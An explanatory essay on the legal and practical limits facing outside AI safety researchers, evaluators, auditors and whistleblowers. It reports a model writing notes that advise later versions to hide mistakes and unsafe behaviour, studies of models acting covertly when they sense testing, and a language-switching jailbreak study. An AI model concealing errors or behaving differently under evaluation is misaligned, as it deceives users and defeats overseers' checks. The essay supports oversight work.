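# Legal and practical constraints on independent AI safety researchers, auditors and whistleblowers

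## The people who check AI companies, and what can stop them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (Laws set the exact threshold by computing power, revenue or both.) Each developer knows far more about its own models than outsiders do, because it keeps the training records, runs most of the safety tests and decides which results go into the system card, the report often published with a new model. Independent oversight means that someone else also examines the models, and that the developer cannot simply stop them from doing so or from speaking about what they find.

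The case for outside review holds even if developers are honest. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that developers cannot fully understand such a new technology by themselves, so even a candid company would publish an incomplete picture. They also argued that outsiders are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer.

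Four kinds of people and organisations check AI companies. An *independent researcher* studies an AI system without being employed or commissioned by its developer. An *evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or practices with the developer's agreement. An *auditor* is also from outside, but checks the developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard or law. A *whistleblower* is a current or former worker who reports danger or wrongdoing at an organisation to someone who can act on it.

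### A model that hides its mistakes

OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had started during training to write notes advising later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from the user (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report). OpenAI published the finding, but a developer that found the same thing in an unreleased model might keep quiet.

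The engineers who read the training transcripts are best placed to notice that a model is hiding errors. Until the model is released, nobody outside the company can query it. Release would give most researchers only *black-box access*, which means they could send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A model that hides errors could well pass their tests. UA.News also mentions earlier work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that models may behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. *White-box access* also lets researchers inspect a model's internals, such as its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, but it would not include the training transcripts, which contain the evidence in this example.

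Confirming the behaviour takes an evaluator, and one recent agreement comes close to this case. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, which will put six people inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what the parties announced. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can bring it out, whether it occurred during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. It will have access to training data, monitoring records and intermediate versions of models. This moves towards an *embedded evaluator*, whose staff work inside the developer with continuing access to non-public systems and records. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo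 may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If the notes turned up in a training run outside the agreed scope, Apollo might never see them.

In general, the more a person can see of an unreleased model, the more tightly contracts restrict what they may tell the public about it. An independent researcher may be free to publish but has no inside evidence. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what it learned in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. An engineer at the company who has read the model's transcripts has the best evidence, but has very probably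 signed a contract against sharing it.

### What each of them depends on, and can lose

Developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and an independent researcher who goes ahead anyway risks a ban from the platform or legal action. Many researchers want a *safe harbor*, a promise or rule that conduct meeting stated conditions will not be punished. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have legal protections and paid reporting schemes. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers called for an equivalent for general-purpose AI, which had none at the time.

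Evaluators depend on the developer for nearly everything they need to do their work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biology capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release but got four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

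An evaluator that displeases an AI company risks not being invited back. Outsiders can hardly detect the effect of this threat, because an evaluator that softens a sentence to keep its access leaves no trace of doing so. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, though it says it takes no other payment from them. This disclosure lets readers allow for the incentive but doesn't remove it.

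An auditor could be in a stronger position if a law or standard set the questions in advance, but few such rules exist yet. NPR reported in September 2026 that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it, and that the leaders of six US companies had voluntarily promised the White House to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Assessments still usually start from what the developer says about itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as tests that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. Such tests can easily miss a danger about which the company has made no claim.

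Whistleblowers depend on their employer for a salary and often for equity, the company shares that can make up much of the pay at a technology firm. They may also be bound by a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), which forbids revealing specified information, or a *non-disparagement agreement*, which forbids criticising the company, even with facts that are already public. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI after he left in 2024.

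Employment law also leaves workers exposed. Most private-sector workers in the United States are *at-will* employees, whom an employer may dismiss at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids the particular reason. Whistleblower law forbids *retaliation*, which means harming a worker, such as by dismissal or demotion, because of a report. But it protects only workers who have made a *protected disclosure*, a report that qualifies because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's belief in it. The motive for a dismissal is also easy to dispute. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the company said the reason was their handling of sensitive information, while the researchers said it was their concern for safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

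| Constraint | Independent researcher | Evaluator or auditor | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Sees released models only, mostly as a black box | Sees what the agreement covers, while it lasts | Sees internal records until the job or the permissions end |
| Contract terms | Terms of service may forbid safety testing | Developer may limit scope and redact evidence | NDA and non-disparagement agreement |
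| Liability | Claims over breach of terms or unauthorised access | Claims over breach of confidence | Claims over breach of NDA or taking trade secrets |
| Loss of job or equity | Indirect, for example if an employer relies on the developer | Loss of future work with the developer | Dismissal, forfeited shares, trouble finding the next job |
| Lack of money | Pays for computing and legal advice | Relies on grants, fees or free computing | Lost income and legal costs |
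| Pressure from governments or litigants | Subpoenas, visa bans | Subpoenas, visa bans | Subpoenas, leak investigations |

Removing one constraint often reveals another. A safe harbor would let researchers test released models without fear of reprisal, but it wouldn't give them access to unreleased ones. Giving an evaluator full access does the public little good if the developer can redact the evidence.

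### Why developers keep secrets

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A *trade secret* is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Training methods, source code and datasets can all qualify, and a rival who obtained them would save the cost of the experiments that produced them. A company that let its staff talk freely could lose this legal protection, which gives companies a reason to use NDAs.

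Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues call it a clear priority to secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders as well as outsiders, through measures such as access controls and insider-threat detection. These measures are also likely to reduce the number of employees who could notice a model hiding its errors, and to flag an employee who copies evidence of it.

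Publishing a detailed account of how to get round a model's refusals helps anyone who wants to do it. A trick that works on one language model often works on many others, so publication can also expose companies that had no warning. The discoverer therefore has a reason to warn those companies privately, but a strict NDA may prevent it. Confidentiality also gives evaluators more access, because a developer with no control over what an evaluator published would probably show that evaluator little beyond what the public can see.

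Bommasani and colleagues take these concerns seriously but doubt that companies yet face a hard choice between disclosure and protecting security or competition. They argue that the industry's norms are so immature that companies could disclose more with little or no harm to either. General facts about a model's risks rarely help an attacker, and there is little reason to protect facts that competitors already know. Specific vulnerabilities should go first to the people who can fix them. Sensitive commercial details can go to the government if it can keep them safe.

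In the case of the model that hides its mistakes, the argument seems right about admitting the behaviour but weaker about releasing the proof. The admission gives a rival very little, but the reward settings and transcripts that prove the behaviour may be worth a good deal, and a reader who cannot see them has to take somebody's word. So it matters who decides what counts as confidential. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes how badly this can go in criminal cases, where courts have denied defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, complains in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its assessors investigate. Apollo's terms answer part of this complaint by letting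 Apollo explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, but OpenAI still chooses whom Apollo may interview.

### Dangerous but not illegal

If the engineer reports the concealed behaviour, whistleblower protections tend to apply only if the report concerns a covered subject and goes through an established channel, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Many existing protections, across sectors and countries, centre on violations of the law, but a manager who carries on training the model may have violated only the company's own safety policy. Bommasani and colleagues gave a similar example in 2025, noting that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol could be clearly risky and still break no law. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, made the same complaint. California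 has since required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which narrows the gap there, but only for what each framework covers.

Tying whistleblower protection to illegality gives courts something definite to check, and it works tolerably well in heavily regulated industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) presents whistleblower programmes as a "force multiplier" for regulation and uses those of the US financial regulators as a model. One of its examples is the smuggling of AI chips into China, which export controls forbid, so a tip about it reports a breach that an agency can act on. A tip about a deceptive model in training may not report a breach of any rule. The EU's AI Act has the same limit, because its right to complain to a market surveillance authority covers infringements of the Act.

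Some statutes protect people who report dangers as well as crimes. US law, for example, protects employees of government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that such protection may not help much with AI, because the nature and timing of the risks are very hard to determine in advance and experts assess them differently. The engineer can show that the model wrote the notes, but it is much harder to show who will be harmed, when, and how likely the harm is. One proposal would therefore protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident.

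Developers can fairly object that this test is very broad. Because experts are so divided, an employee could sincerely hold such a belief about many internal documents, including some that would help a thief or a rival. The strength of this objection probably depends largely on who receives the report. A broad test does a company little harm when the report goes to a regulator with a duty of confidence, and far more when it goes to a newspaper.

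Whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but private companies build most of the models in question. A law that covers only a developer's own employees would also leave out the staff of an embedded evaluator, who may read the same transcripts as the developer's engineers. Extending protections to contractors would cost developers more, since they might need extra reporting channels.

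## Testing a public AI model without the company's permission

Suppose an independent researcher suspects that a popular chatbot, which refuses to describe methods of self-harm in English, will describe them in a less common language. She opens an ordinary paid account, sends several hundred prompts, counts the harmful answers and publishes the result. Different rules apply at each step, and the rules most likely to stop her carry lighter penalties than some of the others.

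Researchers may test a model without permission because asking the company first often leads nowhere. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), a white paper from Germany's society for computer science, describes two attempts to get permission to test ordinary IT products. In one study, more than half of the product managers approached did not reply. An independent security researcher in the EU who tried something similar got replies from 15 per cent, and only about 13 per cent allowed testing without restrictive conditions. Some answers took months. Several AI companies run researcher access programmes, but they often don't tell applicants when they have been rejected.

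### The terms of service

To open an account, the researcher accepts the company's terms of service, a contract that includes a usage policy. The policy restricts what users may ask for and usually forbids *jailbreaking*, which means using prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Her project involves jailbreaking the model, so she probably breaches the contract soon after she starts.

In early 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, examined these rules at seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) For each company's main model, the paper recorded what access the public and researchers had, whether the company paid for reports of flaws, whether it promised researchers any legal protection, and how it handled suspensions. It found that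 most of the companies' terms prohibited many of the techniques that had already exposed flaws in their models. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their policies, and the paper found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

A company that notices a researcher's prompts can suspend the researcher's account at once. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at four of the seven companies they examined (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney), most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot check those cases. The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He had shown that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly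 suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

A suspension can disrupt more than one project, because a researcher's other work often depends on the same account. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers therefore choose milder subjects, such as testing text instead of more disturbing images. Much of the research also focused on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and test on their own machines without risking an account. These observations come from informal discussions among Longpre and colleagues and their peers. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed, and it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely. However, they also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

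Developers have a good reason for these terms. A monitoring system cannot easily distinguish a researcher who sends a stream of requests for self-harm methods from a person in crisis or someone who means to harm another user. Banning the requests themselves lets the company act without first working out the motive. But a researcher who loses access then has to prove her purpose, if the company will listen to her at all.

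The company could also sue her for breach of contract. Courts generally award damages for losses the breach caused, and a few hundred prompts cost a developer very little, so the claim would usually be worth less than the lawyers' fees. But the researcher has to pay a lawyer too, and can afford it far less easily. Some companies openly threaten users in their terms. In late 2023, Midjourney's terms included a warning to users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

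### Whether a jailbreak counts as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or "exceeding authorized access", and allows criminal charges and civil suits. If breaking a website's terms were enough to exceed authorised access, a researcher who tested a model in breach of the company's terms could face either.

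In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information from a computer do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on exceeding authorised access by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job entitled him to use the database, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court ruled in his favour by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

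The researcher looks fairly safe on that test, because her account entitles her to use the chat window and the harmful answers come back through the same window. Some doubt remains, since the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. Longpre and colleagues also note that legal scholars find the analysis complicated for attacks that trick an AI system into misbehaving.

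A researcher faces more legal risk if her prompt makes the system reveal another customer's conversations or the company's internal files, because she has then obtained information that was plainly off limits to her. Opening a second account after a suspension is also risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but that continuing to access the site after the owner has expressly revoked permission can. The case came before *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and a court might now see it differently, but a banned researcher would be unwise to rely on that.

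Criminal charges became less likely in 2022, when the US Justice Department announced a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, with the findings used mainly to promote security or safety. That definition fits someone who finds that a website leaks passwords. It is unclear whether prosecutors would also apply it to safety flaws, such as a chatbot that explains self-harm in one language but not in another. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to cover every kind of unwanted behaviour.

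The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. The department can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. *Van Buren* described loss in terms of technological harm, such as corrupted files, so bad publicity probably would not qualify. A CFAA suit over ordinary prompting therefore seems weak, though it can still be expensive to defend.

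### The copyright rule on digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is a less obvious risk. It prohibits bypassing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress aimed it at people who broke the copy protection on films and music, but software is copyrighted too, and researchers worried that a model's safety filters might count as such a measure. Breaking the rule wilfully for commercial gain is a crime.

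Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress decides whether to grant them. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for testing the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including tests for bias and harmful outputs. In a letter supporting them, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the large number of signatories to an open letter on the subject as evidence that legal uncertainty was deterring research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office in these proceedings, also supported an exemption.

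The Librarian refused the exemption on two grounds. The first was a lack of evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred this research, as explained in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* by HackerOne, which runs programmes through which companies receive reports of flaws. The second was that section 1201 did not cause the problem. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, wrote that the harms the researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with them.

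This reasoning is sound within its limits, since an exemption from copyright law would not reopen our researcher's account if a company suspended it. The refusal even helped her in one respect. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. That covers much of her work, but it would not protect her if she also broke a digital lock, for instance by defeating the encryption on a model's files. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

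### Britain and Germany

The British equivalent of the CFAA is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Its basic offence is knowingly obtaining unauthorised access to a program or data, punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act has no defence for research in the public interest. Whether breaching a company's terms makes access unauthorised would depend heavily on what the company had consented to, and British researchers have no ruling as helpful as *Van Buren* to cite. A prosecution for sending offensive prompts to a chatbot still seems unlikely.

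In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, pledged a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (2026), citing unnamed people briefed by officials, reports that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and that only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use it. That would be about 300 people, or 0.4 per cent of the sector's highly skilled workforce. They would have to carry out the tests personally and stop as soon as they found a vulnerability.

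This defence would not protect our researcher, because she is not scanning a network. If she had to stop at the first harmful answer, she could not measure how often the chatbot gives such answers, which is the finding that matters. The requirement to test in person also suits AI research badly, because researchers often use software to send prompts in bulk. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. In February 2026, MPs had tried to amend the Act through a cybersecurity bill, but they withdrew their clauses after ministers gave assurances. In the summer of 2026, the government still expected to reform the Act through a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

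Section 202a of the German criminal code punishes anyone who overcomes a security measure without authorisation to gain access to data not meant for them. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine. Petersen and colleagues explain that the offence is complete once a person has made access possible, even if they never look at the data, and that motive is irrelevant. Anyone who reports a flaw they found this way therefore also confesses to a crime. Some researchers avoid this by reporting through the federal cybersecurity agency or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, both of which struggle with the volume of reports. Section 202c also punishes people who make or distribute programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence.

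These sections probably matter to chatbot testers only in some cases. An offensive answer is not someone else's protected data. But a prompt that extracts another user's records might well count as overcoming a security measure, and the law would then treat a tester who reported the problem much like someone who stole the records.

Germany has prosecuted people who found security flaws. The security researcher Lilith Wittmann faced a criminal complaint after finding a serious flaw in an app from the CDU, a German political party, even though she had given the party time to fix it before going public. Her case ended well, but courts convicted an IT expert who had found a hole in e-commerce software from the company Modern Solution and checked it himself. Petersen and colleagues attribute the conviction to section 202c, while heise online's *CCC* attributes it to section 202a, which seems the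 better fit for a case about gaining access to password-protected systems.

In 2024 Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to separate acceptable security research from criminal conduct (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024). It would have exempted researchers from section 202a while leaving section 202c as it was. The ministry reasoned that people doing exempt research would no longer have the criminal intent that section 202c requires, but the Chaos Computer Club thought this was not enough. That government never got beyond the draft. The current coalition has promised "legal certainty" for IT security research, but in August 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Raus aus der Grauzone* that this was still only a vague statement of intent. Petersen and colleagues want the law to make the reporter's intention a central test.

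British industry groups told The Record that Germany was among the countries with less restrictive rules than Britain's, but German experts are campaigning against the same German law. Groups that want reform at home may well make foreign law sound less restrictive than it is.

### Publishing the result

Once the researcher has results, she has to decide whom to tell and how much to disclose. The settled practice in software security is for the finder to report a flaw privately, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and then publish, by which time the company should have fixed it. A finder who comes across private data stops testing, reports it immediately and deletes any copies.

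Harmful outputs are harder to handle this way. The company may have no quick fix for behaviour it accidentally trained into the model, and it may not agree that the behaviour is a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers differed widely on whether to warn the company first and whether to publish their prompts. Some shared sensitive findings only with a few close contacts, so other researchers could not check the work. In this case, the researcher might publish the rate of harmful answers and the languages she tested but withhold the exact prompts. This protects vulnerable users but makes the test harder to repeat. Companies sometimes sue critics over what they publish, and such a suit does not depend on how the critic got the information.

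Nearly all the documented reprisals for probing AI models are account suspensions. The legal threats that Longpre and colleagues describe come mostly from older fields, such as computer security and research on social media. They mention one legal argument that directly concerns a chatbot. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI claimed that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. That argument is worrying for researchers, but OpenAI made it against a newspaper that had already sued it.

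Fear of a lawsuit can still change what researchers do. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. Research that never starts leaves very little evidence, so researchers could hardly supply the evidence the Copyright Office asked for. But the lack of evidence doesn't prove that fear is widespread. A survey of researchers who considered testing a model and decided against it would help, because the discussions behind the 2024 paper included only people who went ahead.

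### A promise not to sue or suspend

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two commitments to remove these risks. The first is a *legal safe harbor*, a promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's *vulnerability disclosure policy*, its published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. The company agrees to treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, to bring no claim under the DMCA and to waive any terms of service that would prohibit the work. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

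A company's promise not to sue researchers covers only civil claims. A company cannot protect anyone from prosecution, and some content, particularly some kinds of images, is illegal to generate for any purpose. The paper therefore recommends that governments issue clear guidance or pass laws for researchers who test how models handle illegal material.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) calls it essential that the company not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith", so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company would have had to rely on that company's opinion of her motives.

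A promise not to sue would not restore a researcher's suspended account, so *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* also proposes a *technical safe harbor*, under which the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It suggests two ways to do this. An independent body such as a university could vet researchers beforehand, give them access through its own API keys, and answer for any misuse the company traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar part for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep its power to suspend accounts but offer an appeal, with published criteria, reasons for each decision and reinstatement for researchers it had wrongly penalised.

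A few months later, three of the same researchers, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, proposed the idea to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

### Who has adopted such terms

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024). The paper still described the scope as ambiguous. A researcher without a university post might not know whether her work counts as academic. By mid-2026 OpenAI was inviting outsiders to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and praising "hackers acting in good faith", language that still comes from security research.

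The wording of IBM's safe harbor policy (2025) closely follows the Justice Department's definition. The department requires research to be done "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", but IBM requires it to be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals, the public, and IBM". Read broadly, IBM's wording could exclude a researcher whose accurate findings damaged the company's reputation. The policy also covers only security flaws, so a study of harmful answers would be hard to fit into it.

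In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the closest thing to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. HackerOne describes it as giving "clear authorization and legal protections for researchers testing AI systems in good faith". According to CyberScoop, it extends beyond security to AI safety and to unintended behaviour that can affect security. It builds on HackerOne's 2022 safe harbor for ordinary software, which many companies have adopted.

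This is a template, and it protects a researcher only if the company whose model she is testing has adopted it. HackerOne's launch is not evidence that any frontier developer has. Before starting, she would have to check whether the company's own programme covers harmful outputs as well as security flaws, and whether it protects her account or only promises not to sue.

Disputes about good faith are another weak point. The rules for HackerOne's older framework, in its *Safe Harbor*, exclude research done for extortion, which is easy to agree on. For other disputes, they refer organizations and researchers to "common security research best practices". Security researchers have had decades to develop such practices, but people who test chatbots for harmful answers have far fewer to look to. The rules also name no neutral person to settle disputes.

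### Whether abusers would hide behind it

The main objection to a safe harbor is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon could send the same prompts as a real researcher and, if caught, claim to be testing the company's safeguards. The British government reportedly has a similar worry that a broad legal defense would also protect malicious hackers.

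Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on conduct that people can check afterwards. The man would have to show that he had reported the flaw promptly, respected other people's privacy and followed the programme's rules. If he had done none of this, the company could sue him as it can today, and criminal law would still apply. This seems right for the legal safe harbor. Lawsuits were never a major obstacle to people planning violent crimes, so a promise not to sue good-faith researchers sacrifices little protection against such people. British industry groups say that countries with looser hacking laws have reported no difficulty prosecuting criminals, but these groups have an interest in saying so, and their evidence does not concern chatbots.

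The reply is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because suspending an account can stop abuse in progress. If a company left suspicious accounts open until it had decided whether their users were acting in good faith, some abusers would get the harmful answers they wanted. Checking for good faith afterwards works for the self-harm study, since the answers do no harm while they stay in the researcher's files, but it works badly for tests of weapons knowledge, where a correct answer is dangerous as soon as anyone has it.

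Vetting researchers handles this problem better than the other methods, because a university knows who its researchers are and can lose its access if they misbehave. But it protects only people whom an institution will vouch for. Critics of the British plan object to accreditation for the same reason. Jen Ellis, who advises the UK government on cyber policy, told The Record that such requirements would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Southen, the artist whose account Midjourney kept suspending, might have found it hard to get a university to sponsor him. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies could choose very few partners or exclude the more critical ones.

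Appeals carry the least risk for the developer because it can still suspend a suspicious account immediately. An abuser who falsely claims to be doing research gains only a review, in which he has to explain his prompts to someone who has the logs. Honest researchers face delays, but these matter less if the company has to answer within a fixed time. A sensible approach would be to use appeals for most tests and prior vetting for the few where the output itself is dangerous. The company should not make the final decision in either process, because it would then be judging whether research that embarrasses it was in good faith.

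## How much access outside examiners need and how they get it

Even with full legal protection, the researcher who tested a chatbot for self-harm advice would see only the released product. She could count its harmful answers, but she would need deeper access to find out what the model does without its filters or whether the company already knew about the problem.

| Level of access | What the examiner gets | A safety question that needs it |
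|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers from the released product | Does the product give harmful answers to ordinary users? |
| Interface without safety filters | The same model with its safeguards removed | When it refuses to help with a weapon, is it unable or only unwilling? |
| Fine-tuning | The chance to train the model further on chosen examples | Could someone bring back a dangerous ability with a little extra training? |
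| Internal activations and weights | The model's internal calculations | Does the model recognise a test without mentioning it? |
| Training records | Data, reward settings and intermediate versions | Did training reward the model for hiding mistakes? |
| Internal deployment logs and staff interviews | Records of the company's own use, and the people who saw it | Has the model misbehaved inside the company, and did anyone act? |

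Lower levels of access may give hints about these questions, but not reliable answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released model can hide the upper limit of its abilities. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for the ability to switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Fine-tuning can then reveal abilities that prompts miss. It is especially useful when customers can fine-tune the model too, because an attacker could do the same.

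Activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, matter because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Some write this in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they produce before answering. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Evaluators can't edit a model's reasoning in this way with ordinary query access.

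Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found a 6.5 per cent rate of unspoken awareness of testing, against 0.8 per cent for stated awareness. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a pattern in the activations is weaker evidence than a written statement. Apollo also has an interest in wider access, since its work depends on it. Still, an evaluator who can read only the chain of thought can check the lower figure but not the higher one, which requires access to activations.

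### How much access is enough

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much extra access improves an audit. They trained a small neural network (a *probe*) to do an auditor's job, and varied how far into the model it could see, how many queries it could learn from and how large it could be. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor could make up for less of one resource with more of another.

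One of the three cases, lie detection, took its conversations with four openly available language models from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench. In each conversation, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

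The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the hidden instruction. At the lowest level of access, it had only this text. At the next level, it also had a summary of the log-probabilities, which reflect the probability the model assigned to each word. After that, it was given activations from one hidden layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues trained the probe on 100 to 3,000 conversations and tested it on statements that were not in the training data.

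The score used was AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The averages follow, with the first calculated by subtraction from the reported gain of about 0.17.

| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

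An auditor with 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internals. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer might conclude that it could share one layer and keep the rest private.

I would be wary of that conclusion, and so are Goyal and colleagues.

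On Mistral, one of the four models, access to deeper layers kept helping, and extra conversations could make up for missing layers. Even with full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. When the lie was choosing a different answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. The probes may have learned to detect the effects of an instruction to deceive, which an auditor would rarely find in a model that lies without being told to.

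The other two cases used small classifiers with five inputs. In the first, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups. Once the probe was reasonably large, more queries cut its error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because unequal treatment shows up in the outputs. In the second, the probe had to detect a developer that secretly returned the model's answer to a different question. When it saw only the classifier's predictions, it never beat guessing, however many queries it had. The probe's score rose by 0.08 when it was given the classifier's raw score, and by a further 0.06 when it was given the last hidden layer.

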